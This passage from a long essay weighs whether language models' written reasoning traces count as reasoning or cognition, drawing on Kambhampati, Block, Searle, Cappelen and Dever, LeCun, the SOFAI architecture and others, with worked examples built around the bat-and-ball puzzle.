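Training then amounts to learning which PA suits which task. The inequality doesn't require PA to be understandable to a person. But it also holds when PA is a sound derivation, since writing "2x = 0.10" makes "5 cents" more likely. The inequality is therefore compatible with both views, and the dispute is over whether PA helps because of what it states. The researchers call their proposal speculative.

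Their position is narrower than the paper's title suggests. They accept that traces improve accuracy and that some passages may make sense to a reader, but they deny that traces must have a meaning users can rely on. The claim doesn't cover tool calls, the instructions a model sends to other programs, because those programs must be able to act on them. Even if the claim is right, a model could reason in its activations while writing a trace that explains nothing, so evidence against the trace is not necessarily evidence for retrieval.

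The warning about false confidence doesn't depend on the retrieval view. In a study from the same group, people who couldn't check an answer themselves trusted it more when they saw the reasoning trace or a summary of the trace, whether or not the answer was right.

### Mitchell's position and McDermott's warning

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is more guarded. She told Quanta Magazine that the reasoning method works, but that the text it produces isn't necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model, and that much of it isn't useful and can be removed. These remarks don't commit her to the view that machine reasoning is retrieval. In the introduction to a podcast interview, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she goes further and describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human cognitive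 mechanisms. She is denying that models think as people do, but her description allows that they could have another kind of cognition.

She thinks the mechanism matters more for some uses than for others. Biologists use AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, although nobody knows exactly which statistical associations it relies on. But if a model is right for the wrong reasons, its past successes are a poor guide to the next case, especially where nobody can check the answer.

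Mitchell has also revived an old complaint about vocabulary. Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised "wishful mnemonics", names that credit a program with the ability its author hopes it has. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND assumes what has yet to be shown. McDermott advised calling it G0034 instead and then trying to convince people that it implements some part of understanding. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, counts the uncritical acceptance of such names among four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report that summarises her argument, gives the example of a program that extracts information from texts. People naturally call this "reading" and then assume that it resembles human reading.

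"Thinking mode" is an obvious term to rename in the same way. But McDermott's test only shifts the burden of proof, since a program called G0034 might still understand something. The test also applies to the critics' own words. "Retrieval", "memory" and "mumbling" come from descriptions of people and databases, and someone has to show that they fit a neural network too.

John Thompson, who writes books about AI, objects to the vocabulary more bluntly in Turing Post. He says that language models infer very fast, but that reasoning involves some original thought. In his view, a model given more time to "think" is only "looping until a condition is met", which he calls goal-seeking. But a model that answers "5 cents" at once also loops, because it too generates its answer token by token. A person doing long division also repeats a procedure until a condition is met. Whether the repetition amounts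 to reasoning depends on what each round contributes, which Thompson's description leaves out.

### Block's lookup table

All these critics assume that a system can give the right answers without reasoning. The philosopher Ned Block defended a general version of that assumption in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it, and he rejects the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it.

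Block imagines programmers who list every hour-long typed conversation in which one party gives only replies they judge sensible. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B, C and prints its fourth sentence, and so on. The machine can converse sensibly about anything for an hour, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers.

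Another of his examples makes the same point. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and does well by copying each one's moves against the other. Once people learn this, his play is no longer evidence that he is good at chess.

Block's argument rules out only one sort of mechanism, and he thinks Martians with psychological mechanisms quite different from ours could be fully intelligent. He admits that he cannot spell out the "richness" of processing that the machine lacks.

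The argument shows that correct answers alone, however many, cannot prove that a language model reasons. A functionalist can agree, since functionalism concerns what a system's internal states do as well as what it outputs. The argument doesn't show that any actual language model works like the machine.

### What the numbers rule out

Block raises the objection that no one could build his machine. There are about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10^15 of them make sense, there are 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations of 100 sentences. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are making a claim about the concept of intelligence. That is a fair reply in philosophy, but it doesn't support the view that existing models are lookup tables.

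A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens faces

50,000^100 = 10^(100 × log₁₀ 50,000) ≈ 10^470

possible strings of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish. Block's guess about sentences keeps the square root of the total, and the same guess here would leave 10^235. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that Google trained PaLM 2, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3.6 trillion tokens of text. A text of that length contains at most about 3.6 × 10^12 different runs of 100 tokens. No model could store an answer for each possible prompt, and no training text could supply one. A literal n-gram model would have the same problem, because it would almost never have seen the preceding hundred tokens before.

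*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) turns this into a measure. A table with m entries of b bits each has an "intelligence density" of

I = log₂ m / (m × b)

With 1,024 entries of 10 bits, the density is 10/10,240, or about 0.001. If the table doubles in length, the density falls to about 0.0005. For conversations of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, the table needs 10^400 entries and its density is effectively zero. The measure captures part of what Block meant by richness, since it is higher for systems that handle many cases with little storage. But a pocket calculator also scores far higher than a table of sums, and few people would say that it reasons.

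So a language model must generalise somehow, but that doesn't show that it generalises on any particular question. The answer to a famous puzzle can easily be in the training text, and Millière and Buckner point out that networks can memorise millions of examples with random labels, where there is no rule to learn. They propose starting from the null hypothesis that a model works like a lookup table, and keeping that hypothesis until evidence refutes it. But they conclude that models can also blend learned patterns flexibly enough to produce new outputs.

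The numbers don't refute Kambhampati either, since he never claimed the retrieval was exact. His view depends on how far models generalise. A model might recognise the bat-and-ball puzzle in new wording and repeat "5 cents". It might handle new prices by subtracting the difference from the total and halving the result, so that with a total of $2.40 and a difference of $2 the ball costs 20 cents. That formula works for any prices, but it fails if the puzzle adds a glove that costs twice as much as the ball. If the three items cost $5 together and the bat still costs $1 more than the ball, the model has to set up x + (x + 1) + 2x = 5, where x is the price of the ball, and solve it to get $1. A model that could build the right equation for any such variation would be hard to describe as retrieving.

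*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes an experiment in which a network learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. The network first memorised sums, then learned a general algorithm, and finally lost what it had memorised. A network that memorises early in training may therefore not keep doing so, though the experiment covered only one kind of sum.

Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that some of what language models do is driven by internal representations, which he contrasts with memorisation and table lookup. Approximate retrieval doesn't fit neatly into either category. Kambhampati describes it as a search through a space where geometric relationships encode similarities of meaning, which sounds like using representations.

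### What the view predicts

Almost any success can be explained after the fact as "approximate retrieval," so the value of the idea depends on what it predicts in advance. If models retrieve, they should do worse on a familiar problem when it is disguised, even if its logic stays the same. Kambhampati and his group tested this on planning problems such as Blocks World, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks. GPT-4 produced correct plans in about 30% of cases. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, its performance fell sharply, while standard planning programs had no trouble. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the test is still well designed. However, people are also sensitive to content, since they tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and nobody infers from this that people never reason.

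Kambhampati also expects models to be no better at checking answers than at producing them, because they would do both by retrieval. For many problems checking is easier, so a system that really reasoned should benefit from checking its answers. When R1 and QwQ checked their work unprompted, they corrected almost none of their wrong answers, as he would expect. But they often found the right answer when Chen, Wu and colleagues prompted them to look for the cause of an error, and retrieval alone doesn't obviously explain that.

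Kambhampati's account of the tokens implies that false or irrelevant traces could work about as well as correct ones, and his group reports results of this kind. If the answer depended on what the steps state, changing them should change the answer. The account also implies that the length of a trace depends on how familiar a problem is rather than how hard it is. Kambhampati and colleagues trained a small model on complicated mazes and then gave it open spaces with no walls, where finding a path is trivial. It often wrote extremely long traces and failed. This result is consistent with retrieval, but a model trained only on mazes is not very representative of models with broad training.

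Kambhampati thinks models mostly don't learn the algorithm behind a reasoning process. He therefore predicts that each has an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps of a problem its training lets it follow correctly. More training would extend this limit but not remove it. He believes Apple researchers exposed such a limit in 2025, while Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI attributes their results to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

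Accuracy can fall on longer problems whether a model is retrieving answers or applying an algorithm. A system that applies the right algorithm but gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish 100 steps without error about 90% of the time (0.999^100) and 1,000 steps about 37% of the time. If the model is retrieving, accuracy should drop sharply just beyond the lengths that training covered, even when the individual steps are no harder.

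## The case that machine reasoning is a kind of cognition

People who credit language models with cognition mean different things by it. Some claim only that a model can reason without understanding what it writes, while others think ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and plans. Evidence for the first claim may barely support the second, and some of the arguments don't depend on reasoning traces.

### Simulated reasoning

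In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026), the ethicist Hendrik Kempt and the computer scientist Alon Lavie make the modest claim that the "stochastic parrot" metaphor no longer fits reasoning models. Emily Bender and colleagues proposed the metaphor in 2021 for language models that string likely words together without understanding them. Kempt and Lavie think it may fit a model that has only learned to predict text.

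The difference is that, with further training, a reasoning model can try one approach, find an error in what it has written and try another. It can get new information from its own sentences, whereas a parrot learns nothing from listening to itself. Kempt and Lavie also cite Merrill and Sabharwal's result that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, can solve a larger class of problems if they write intermediate steps than if they answer in a single step.

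Kempt and Lavie call this simulated reasoning because the model imitates a person thinking aloud. They still count it as reasoning, which they define as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity. They think a system can have this ability purely as a matter of behaviour.

Kempt and Lavie treat simulated reasoning as a subset of human reasoning because people do it too. A child can get correct answers by copying the steps of long division before understanding why they work, and adults often use shortcuts whose principles they never grasped. People can also do things that Kempt and Lavie doubt models can do, such as deducing consequences from principles or rejecting a claim because it describes something impossible. They compare simulated reasoning to Kahneman's fast thinking, although most people who use the dual-process analogy put reasoning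 models on the slow side. The comparison makes sense on their account because a long reasoning trace may still consist of learned routines.

The definition is the weak point, because Block's conversation machine also solves problems, as far as anyone can tell from its behaviour. The phrase "one's own intellectual capacity" would exclude the machine, because the intelligence belongs to its programmers, but then behaviour alone is not enough and someone has to say what the capacity consists of. Kempt and Lavie also rely heavily on self-correction, which R1 and QwQ seldom managed unprompted.

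Kempt and Lavie admit that the process is brittle, since one wrong step can spoil everything after it, and that models lack common sense and grounding, a connection between words and experience of the world. They also consider the bolder interpretation that the reasoning trace puts into words a symbolic process already going on inside the network, but find little reason so far to believe it. They defend the view that models can reason without understanding, so someone who thinks cognition requires understanding could accept all of this and still deny that models have cognition.

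### The functionalist argument

A functionalist would count the imitation as reasoning because, to a functionalist, reasoning means taking premises, forming intermediate results, checking them and revising the ones that fail. On this view, any system whose internal states carry out these steps is reasoning, whether it runs on neurons or chips. If some language models have such states, those models reason.

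In one version of the bat-and-ball puzzle, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, a glove costs twice as much as the ball, and the three together cost $5. Suppose a model forgets the doubling and writes x + (x + 1) + x = 5, which gives x = 4/3. It then checks the prices and finds that a $1.33 ball, a $2.33 bat and a $2.67 glove add up to $6.33. It goes back, writes 2x for the glove, and gets $1 for the ball. A functionalist would count this as reasoning if the failed check caused the correction. Their order alone is not enough, since the model might have learned that solutions of this kind usually contain a false start.

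The argument therefore makes a claim about what the model would have done if its intermediate results had been different. If the check had come to $5, the model should have kept its equation. If somebody changed an intermediate result, the answer should change with it, or the model should detect the discrepancy. This is how functionalism avoids Block's objection to purely behavioural tests. The machine he imagines looks up each reply whole, so it has no intermediate results to change.

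One difficulty is that very simple programs meet the functionalist description of reasoning. A short Sudoku solver starts from the given digits, tries a number, checks it against the rules and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. A functionalist can accept that the solver reasons about Sudoku, much as LeCun uses the word for any search for a plan that scores well against an objective. A model can then easily count as reasoning, but its reasoning is weak evidence of cognition. A functionalist can instead require more, for instance that the same process work across many subjects and connect with beliefs and goals. Reasoning would then be better evidence of cognition but harder to establish.

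Functionalism also doesn't require the process to resemble human thought, but Sébastien Bubeck, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, claims a resemblance. Quanta Magazine asked him whether the proof of the unit distance problem had come from methods outside the model's chain of thought, such as verification by Lean, a program that checks proofs. He replied that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and that people don't use Lean when they reason.

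If Bubeck is right about how the model produced the proof, its success cannot be explained by ordinary software around the model doing the checking. Kambhampati and Mitchell both think such software explains part of what current systems achieve. But a model can work unaided without working as humans do. A chess program, for example, needs no outside help, and it wins by searching far more positions than any human player could. Bubeck also invites people to look at the chain of thought, but the rewritten summary that OpenAI released is likely to look more human than the original.

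### From answering questions to having a mind

In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) make the most ambitious claim, that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They argue from two premises that it understands language, knows and believes things, wants things, makes plans and acts on them.

Cappelen and Dever call their first premise the observation premise. They say that when a user asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. When a user tells it that Gareth Evans, not John McDowell, wrote *The Varieties of Reference*, it acknowledges the mistake. Cappelen and Dever treat these descriptions as observations, comparable to seeing that another person has answered a question.

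The other premise, the holistic network premise, links such abilities to the rest of a mind. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it and believes what it knows. Answering is a speech act and therefore an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals and answers that suit the questions can reason. On this premise, if ChatGPT answers questions, it also has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals, and it can reason.

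Cappelen and Dever deny that their argument is functionalist. They claim that answering questions is strong evidence of a mind, not that having a mind consists in answering questions. If Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, he could be innocent, but that possibility alone is no reason to stop suspecting him. They think Block's machine likewise shows only that the evidence could mislead. A sceptic has to name a feature that minds need and then show that language models lack it.

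Cappelen and Dever have a good answer to critics who say that a model is "just" predicting text. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. Likewise, a description of how a model generates words leaves open what else may be true of it. This doesn't fully answer Kambhampati, who also points to failures that retrieval would explain. Cappelen and Dever describe one such failure themselves. In the original puzzle, a farmer must ferry a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river in a boat that holds only one of them besides himself. They changed the puzzle so that everything fits in the boat at once, and ChatGPT still gave the original solution with its many crossings.

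Defenders of machine cognition reply that eight-year-olds also contradict themselves and make things up, yet nobody doubts that they have minds, so having a mind cannot require avoiding such errors. This counters the claim that errors prove there is no mind. It is weaker evidence that ChatGPT was reasoning about the boat, because a creature with a mind can also repeat a remembered solution without thinking.

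The observation premise is where I would expect most readers to disagree.

Cappelen and Dever support the claim that machine reasoning is a kind of cognition by arguing that humans are excellent at detecting minds. People almost never mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for an object, and Cappelen and Dever would put the success rate well above 99%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, is a weaker counterexample than it might seem, because in one transcript a company vice-president who didn't know he was typing to it lost patience after four of its sentences. People have had billions of exchanges with current models and still describe them as understanding and answering.

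How much this evidence is worth depends on how likely it would be without a mind. In terms of odds, where M stands for having a mind and E for the fluent answers:

odds(M given E) = odds(M) × P(E given M) / P(E given not M)

Few innocent people stand over corpses with knives, so in Jones's case the last fraction is large. If it were 1,000, it would raise a probability of 20% to 99.6%. But developers train language models on human writing, and that training might produce fluent answers with or without a mind. If the probability of such answers were 0.95 with a mind and 0.90 without one, the same 20% would rise only to about 21%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A good record of judging neighbours and refrigerators doesn't supply them, because neither is a mindless thing trained to talk like a person. Billions of exchanges don't help much either if everyone reacts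 to fluent language in the same way. Cappelen and Dever could fairly reply that nobody has shown that a system without understanding can produce such answers, but that leaves the question open.

### Thinking without consciousness

Some people reject all these arguments because they believe thinking must be conscious. Masley (2026) disagrees in a blog essay, *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*. He uses Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to have an experience, and access consciousness, which is the availability of information to many parts of a mind at once. Masley claims that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on either kind. Where they do, he says, they depend on forms of access that current models can replicate, though he doesn't claim that models feel anything.

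He argues against a picture of the mind that he calls folk-Cartesianism, in which thinking, understanding and experience always occur together, unified by an inner observer who watches thoughts go by. If they can occur separately, a model might have some of them and lack others. Evans and Stanovich's definition of deliberate thinking gives his argument some support because it does not include consciousness.

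The opposite view has serious defenders. The New York Review of Books describes a book that makes consciousness the essence of the mind, so that every mental phenomenon is either conscious or could become so. On this view, a belief can exist while nobody is thinking about it, but something that could never be conscious cannot think. Anyone who holds this view will reject Masley's claim from the start.

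Even if Masley is right that thinking doesn't require consciousness, that doesn't show that models think. He separately claims that current models have the qualities that are necessary and sufficient for thinking. He also defends the vocabulary. Nobody objects when people say that a forklift "lifts", although only humans and animals used to lift things, and "computer" was once a human job title. Masley thinks such words mislead when they imply abilities a machine lacks, but that avoiding them can also mislead by hiding abilities it has. Lifting is easy to recognise because the load ends up higher, but it is much less clear that thinking can be recognised by its results.

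### The storm and the sum

John Searle's best-known objection is that a computer can't understand merely by simulating understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) points out that a simulated fire doesn't burn anything down and a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and he sees no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to be different.

Searle imagines a man in a room who can't read Chinese. The man receives slips of paper with a story and some questions in Chinese, and an English rule book tells him which characters to send back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what the story is about. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. His example was a 1970s program that answered questions about restaurant stories, but he meant the conclusion to cover any computer simulation of any mental phenomenon,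 according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*.

Searle accepts that something non-living could have a mind. He calls the brain a machine and allows that an artificial machine might think if it had the brain's causal powers. He compares thought to lactation, since no one expects a simulation of lactation to produce milk. But he never identifies the causal powers that thought requires, so nobody can check whether a computer has them.

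The obvious reply is that some simulations produce the real thing. If a program simulates an abacus adding 27 and 15, the result is 42, and a shopkeeper can use it to make out a bill. A simulation preserves the relations between states but not the material, so a simulated storm can't produce rain, which depends on water, but a simulated abacus can produce a real sum, which depends only on relations between numbers.

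Deduction looks more like the sum than the simulated storm. x = 1 follows from x + (x + 1) + 2x = 5 no matter who or what works it out, and the same is true of any valid proof. The simulated storm also supports this side of the argument. It doesn't make anyone wet, but it can produce a real forecast, which is the purpose of a meteorologist's reasoning.

Searle could accept most of this. He says that his desk adding machine can calculate, and he denies only that its states are about anything. He says a computer that prints "4" has no idea that "4" means 4. The reply therefore establishes that a machine can carry out the steps of an inference, but not that it understands them. The comparison with a sum also becomes strained in three places.

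Most everyday reasoning depends on what the words are about, unlike algebra, which works the same way whether x is the price of a ball or the weight of a fish. Cappelen and Dever argue that words get their reference from a history of use. People can talk about Plato without having met him because their use of the name goes back to him through other speakers, and a model's use of it goes back to him through the human writing it was trained on. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) shares their view that traditional philosophical accounts contain anthropomorphic assumptions. But the characters in Searle's Chinese room have the same sort of history, since Chinese speakers wrote them, and the man in the room still doesn't understand them. A history of use may explain what a word refers to without showing that its user understands it.

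Having something at stake matters more for decisions than for deductions. A calculator can work out a safe dose of a drug without caring about the patient, but deciding whether to take the drug also requires judging some outcomes as good or bad. A model's goals come from its training and instructions, and Cappelen and Dever think they count as goals regardless of their source. Anyone who believes that only a creature with something to lose can have real reasons will disagree.

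The last problem is that reasoning about the world depends on accurate information about it. Unlike a sum, which is correct if it follows the rules of arithmetic, a forecast is correct only if it matches the weather, and a program is unlikely to achieve that without measurements. Cappelen and Dever asked ChatGPT 3.5, a model now long out of date, for the record time for crossing the English Channel on foot. Its answer named a man who had supposedly walked across at low tide in 1975, in about five hours. When they asked whether such a crossing was possible, the answer was no, because the water was too deep. The model had the relevant fact but didn't use it to reject the story. Newer models may avoid this mistake, and a model with search tools can look things up, but well-formed steps don't guarantee true premises, in models or in people.

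### Which claims need the written reasoning to matter

Researchers have found that traces can misreport what led to an answer. This threatens some of the claims above much more than others.

| Claim | If the written chain had no effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Kempt and Lavie: simulated reasoning is reasoning | It would lose its main support, because the model would gain nothing from its own text |
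| The functionalist argument | It would survive only if the model formed and checked intermediate results in its activations |
| Cappelen and Dever: ChatGPT has beliefs, goals and understanding | It would stand, because the argument starts from conversations and sets inner workings aside |
| Masley: thinking mostly doesn't depend on consciousness | It would stand, because it concerns what thinking requires |
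| Bubeck: the model reasons as a human would | It would lose the evidence he offers, which is the chain of thought |

A chain of thought can also affect the answer without stating the reasons for it. Kempt and Lavie mention an experiment in which a model needed extra tokens to do a task, but meaningless filler worked as well as written reasoning. A functionalist could still look for reasoning in the activations. Kempt and Lavie need the reasoning to be in the text, because a model can't correct itself by reading meaningless tokens.

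## The case that necessary parts of cognition are still missing

Some researchers accept that language models do something like fast thinking, and even that reasoning models deliberate a little, but think both kinds of model lack a part that cognition needs. They disagree about which part, and the main candidates are causal models, planning, control over when to think, thought that continues between questions, and contact with the physical world. It also matters what the part is supposed to be necessary for, because a machine might need it to think as people do but still be able to reason without it.

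### Causal models and reusable concepts

In a 2019 lecture, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, called for a move from "System 1 deep learning" to "System 2 deep learning". *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) sets out the programme in detail. It starts from how people deal with new situations, such as a driver who can chat with a passenger on the usual route home but has to stop talking and think at a road block. Neural networks at the time did well on questions that resembled their training data and worse when conditions changed. Goyal and Bengio thought more data and computing power would not close this gap, and that networks also needed new built-in assumptions about how the world is organised.

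One such assumption is that the world runs on causal mechanisms. An equation that makes each year's GDP 1.05 times the last may fit a country's records and then fail when circumstances change, while E = mc² stays true. An intervention usually alters only a few mechanisms, so a learner that represents each one separately can keep the rest of its knowledge. Another assumption is that known concepts combine in new ways. People can follow a science-fiction story about events that could never happen to them because they already understand the concepts in it.

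At Dalhousie University in Canada, Trappenberg, in *Position paper*, compares language models to System 1 and describes System 2 as a causal model, a graph of what influences what. His example concerns smoking (S), anxiety (A) and cancer (C). Suppose, contrary to fact, that anxiety causes cancer, that smoking doesn't, and that anxious people smoke to calm down. Cancer will then be more common among smokers, although making people smoke would give nobody cancer. The notation do(S) stands for making people smoke whether they want to or not:

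P(C | S) = Σ_A P(C | S, A) · P(A | S)

P(C | do(S)) = Σ_A P(C | S, A) · P(A)

Suppose half of all people are anxious, and 80% of anxious people and 20% of the others smoke. Suppose also that 20% of anxious people and 5% of the others get cancer, whether or not they smoke. Then 17% of smokers get cancer, but only 8% of non-smokers do. Yet the overall cancer rate would be 12.5% whether everyone had to smoke or nobody could. A system that learns only which things occur together will wrongly predict that forcing people to smoke would raise the rate and that banning smoking would lower it.

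Trappenberg concludes that a learner has to intervene in the world, which is not really part of how language models learn. That conclusion is too strong, because the second formula uses only quantities that a survey could measure, as long as anxiety is the only common cause. The learner still needs to know the causal graph, but it could get that from somebody else's experiment, as most people do.

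Neither version of the argument says that all reasoning requires causal models, since the algebra of the bat and ball problem involves no causes. Goyal and Bengio want AI to handle new situations after few examples as flexibly as people do, while Trappenberg wants to understand the human mind. He thinks the reasons that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 give are most likely memorised associations, but even if such models do reason, he says, their reasoning may not explain how people reason.

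Developers haven't supplied these parts in the form Goyal and Bengio had in mind, but reasoning models may have learned some of the same structure. Goyal and Bengio describe built-in assumptions as "training data in disguise" and accept that more data can make up for weak ones. This undermines the claim that these parts are necessary, although they expect good assumptions to keep their advantage where a new situation offers few examples. A model that can write out the calculation above can do at least some causal reasoning, but only tests can show whether it would recognise the same structure in an unfamiliar case.

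### Planning with a model of the world

In *World Models*, LeCun (2026) calls agents built on language models System 1 because they map a situation to an action with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". His System 2 is planning with a world model, which he earlier called Mode-2. *World Models* is a set of lecture slides that also promotes AMI Labs, a company he works with that builds systems of this kind, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

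He defines a world model as a causal model that predicts the outcome of an intervention on a system. It doesn't predict every detail, and he insists that it is neither a simulator nor a video generator. In his example, someone in a New York office wants to get to Paris. The high-level plan is to reach the airport and board a plane. Reaching the airport then becomes the goal of a more detailed plan to go down to the street and find a taxi. The traveler doesn't need to plan the whole journey in terms of muscle movements, which would be impossible.

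The argument for necessity comes from tasks that people do without specific training. A 10-year-old can clear a dinner table and load the dishwasher at the first attempt, and a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours. An agent that has only learned which action goes with which situation needs examples that cover the situations it will meet, whereas an agent that can predict consequences can work out what to do in a new one. LeCun defines intelligence as this ability to handle new tasks with little or no training, so he regards planning as necessary for intelligence. He also treats planning as necessary for reasoning, and describes both as a search for the lowest-scoring solution (LeCun, 2023).

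LeCun's description of language models is too sweeping for current systems. A coding agent can write that deleting a function will break two others, compare the deletion with a different change, and choose the latter. The agent has predicted consequences, even if it did so in words and with no guarantee of a thorough search. LeCun also points out that any house cat can plan complex actions. This shows that planning doesn't require language, but it doesn't rule out planning in language.

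LeCun's case is stronger for physical tasks, where the relevant details are hard to put into words. Some systems already plan with learned world models. DINO-WM, for example, searches for robot actions whose predicted result is closest to a target state, and V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video and then adapted to robot planning. These systems provide only a small-scale version of what LeCun thinks is missing. He says current robots are nowhere near as intelligent as a child who can load a dishwasher.

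### Deciding when to think

LeCun's proposed machine also includes a "configurator", which prepares the other modules for each task, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*. VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* gives the example of looking for something to drive in a nail. The configurator would set the perception module to look for heavy, solid objects and set the cost module to assess whether one is near and easy to handle. Some researchers think the missing part is metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking.

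*Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues, 2025) presents an architecture called SOFAI, short for Slow and Fast AI. It has fast solvers, which rely on past experience, slow solvers, which usually follow explicit rules, and a separate metacognitive controller. A fast solver always runs first and passes its solution and its confidence to the controller, and a slow solver runs only if the controller calls it. This closely resembles the default account of human thinking, in which a quick answer comes first and deliberate thought may or may not step in.

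The controller decides in up to two phases. It first checks whether the fast solution is good enough, given the solver's confidence and past record, and whether there is time for the slow solver. If that doesn't settle the matter, it calls the slow solver only when

expected gain in reward > cost of slow thinking

In one experiment, the penalty for using the slow solver depends on that solver's average time per move divided by the time remaining. If the average is 2 seconds, this ratio is 0.1 with 20 seconds left and 0.5 with 4 seconds left, so the controller becomes less likely to use the slow solver as time runs out.

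In that experiment, SOFAI had to find routes across a grid with an unknown goal and hidden penalties. After every 25 routes, its controller rebuilt some of the recent fast-solver routes with the slow solver. If the rebuilt routes were better, it used the slow solver more. SOFAI built 500 routes on each of ten grids and relied mostly on the fast solver after about the first 150, much as people come to do a practised task automatically.

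Fabiano and colleagues' own table does not support their claim that SOFAI beat both solvers on every measure. SOFAI had the best average reward, −156, compared with −208 for the slow solver and −622 for the fast one. But its routes averaged 16.3 steps, compared with 11.5 for the slow solver and 21.6 for the fast one, and it took longer than the fast solver. SOFAI is a reasonable compromise, with fewer penalties than either solver alone.

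The other experiment used planning problems such as rearranging blocks. The fast solver was Plansformer, a small language model for code that the researchers had trained further on planning. The slow solvers were two conventional planning programs, FastDownward and LPG. The table shows averages over six kinds of problem, with 100 of each.

| Planner | Time in seconds | Correct plans | Correct and shortest plans |
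|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer | 2.21 | 70.83% | 68.00% |
| FastDownward | 17.07 | 76.17% | 76.17% |
| LPG | 0.66 | 100% | 45.50% |
| SOFAI with Plansformer and FastDownward | 8.72 | 84.33% | 81.00% |
| SOFAI with Plansformer and LPG | 2.44 | 100% | 76.17% |

LPG solved every problem by itself and was faster than Plansformer, the supposedly fast solver. Adding Plansformer and the controller made the system slower, but it found many more of the shortest plans because SOFAI keeps Plansformer's correct plans and uses LPG for the rest. As the table shows, Plansformer's correct plans are nearly always the shortest possible, whereas LPG's often contain unnecessary steps.

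The controller's job was easy because a separate program checked each plan by simulating it. A person who wonders whether 10 cents is right has no such program and needs another way to tell that the answer might be wrong. The experiment therefore shows that choosing between solvers is useful when a reliable check exists, but it provides little evidence about how a system could judge its own answers without one.

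Fabiano and colleagues favour a separate controller because they want better and more flexible decisions, and partly because people still make important choices on a language model's behalf, such as how to prompt it. They don't claim that a machine without a controller can't reason. Current models, including Claude and OpenAI's, now make some of these choices themselves, such as how much to reason about a given question, but they are less dependable at noticing their own errors. In any case, metacognition seems too demanding a condition for reasoning. Someone who works through a proof correctly but can't tell which of her proofs are sound is still reasoning, though not very well.

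### Thinking between questions

People also think when nobody has asked them anything. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) makes this central to True Intelligence, its term for genuine, human-like cognition as opposed to human-like performance.

They originally objected that a model deliberates only because someone prompts it to, and called chain-of-thought reasoning "coerced mimicry". In a later version of the paper, they withdraw that objection because reinforcement learning has produced models that reason at length without being told to. They now object that a reasoning model deliberates when it receives a query but does nothing between queries. Its representations don't keep activating and recombining, and no mechanism selects which of them deserve deliberate attention.

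The argument is based on how the brain works. A set of regions called the default mode network is active when a person is at rest. It sustains associations that can lead from a smell to a childhood memory, then to an emotion and an abstract thought. On one interpretation, a second network picks out the few associations that matter and passes them to a third, which handles deliberate thinking. Most of the activity never reaches awareness.

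The description of current models is right, at least for an ordinary chatbot, which runs no forward passes between one message and the next. An agent that works for hours has fewer gaps, but it is still pursuing a task. A developer could run a model on a timer with its own notes as input, but this would not be enough for Subasioglu and Subasioglu, who ask for evidence that the system recombines its representations while no task is under way and that only a selected fraction of the results reaches deliberation. None of the systems they assess clearly meets this requirement.

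It isn't clear why cognition should require continuous thought. If a mathematician fell into a dreamless sleep after every question and woke up for the next, her proofs would still be the result of reasoning. Continuous thought may explain why people have ideas in the shower, and a machine without it may be less original. But Subasioglu and Subasioglu describe the brain as evidence about which features suffice for general intelligence. That evidence can't show that any of the features is necessary, because a single example can't separate essential features from incidental ones. Their argument is most convincing as a claim about human-like cognition.

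### Contact with the world

The grounding argument says that concepts mean little to a system that has never perceived or handled what they refer to. Subasioglu and Subasioglu give the example of "heavy". A language model can define the word perfectly, but in their view it doesn't really grasp why a person can pick up a big hollow box more easily than a small lump of solid metal, because it has never felt weight or effort.

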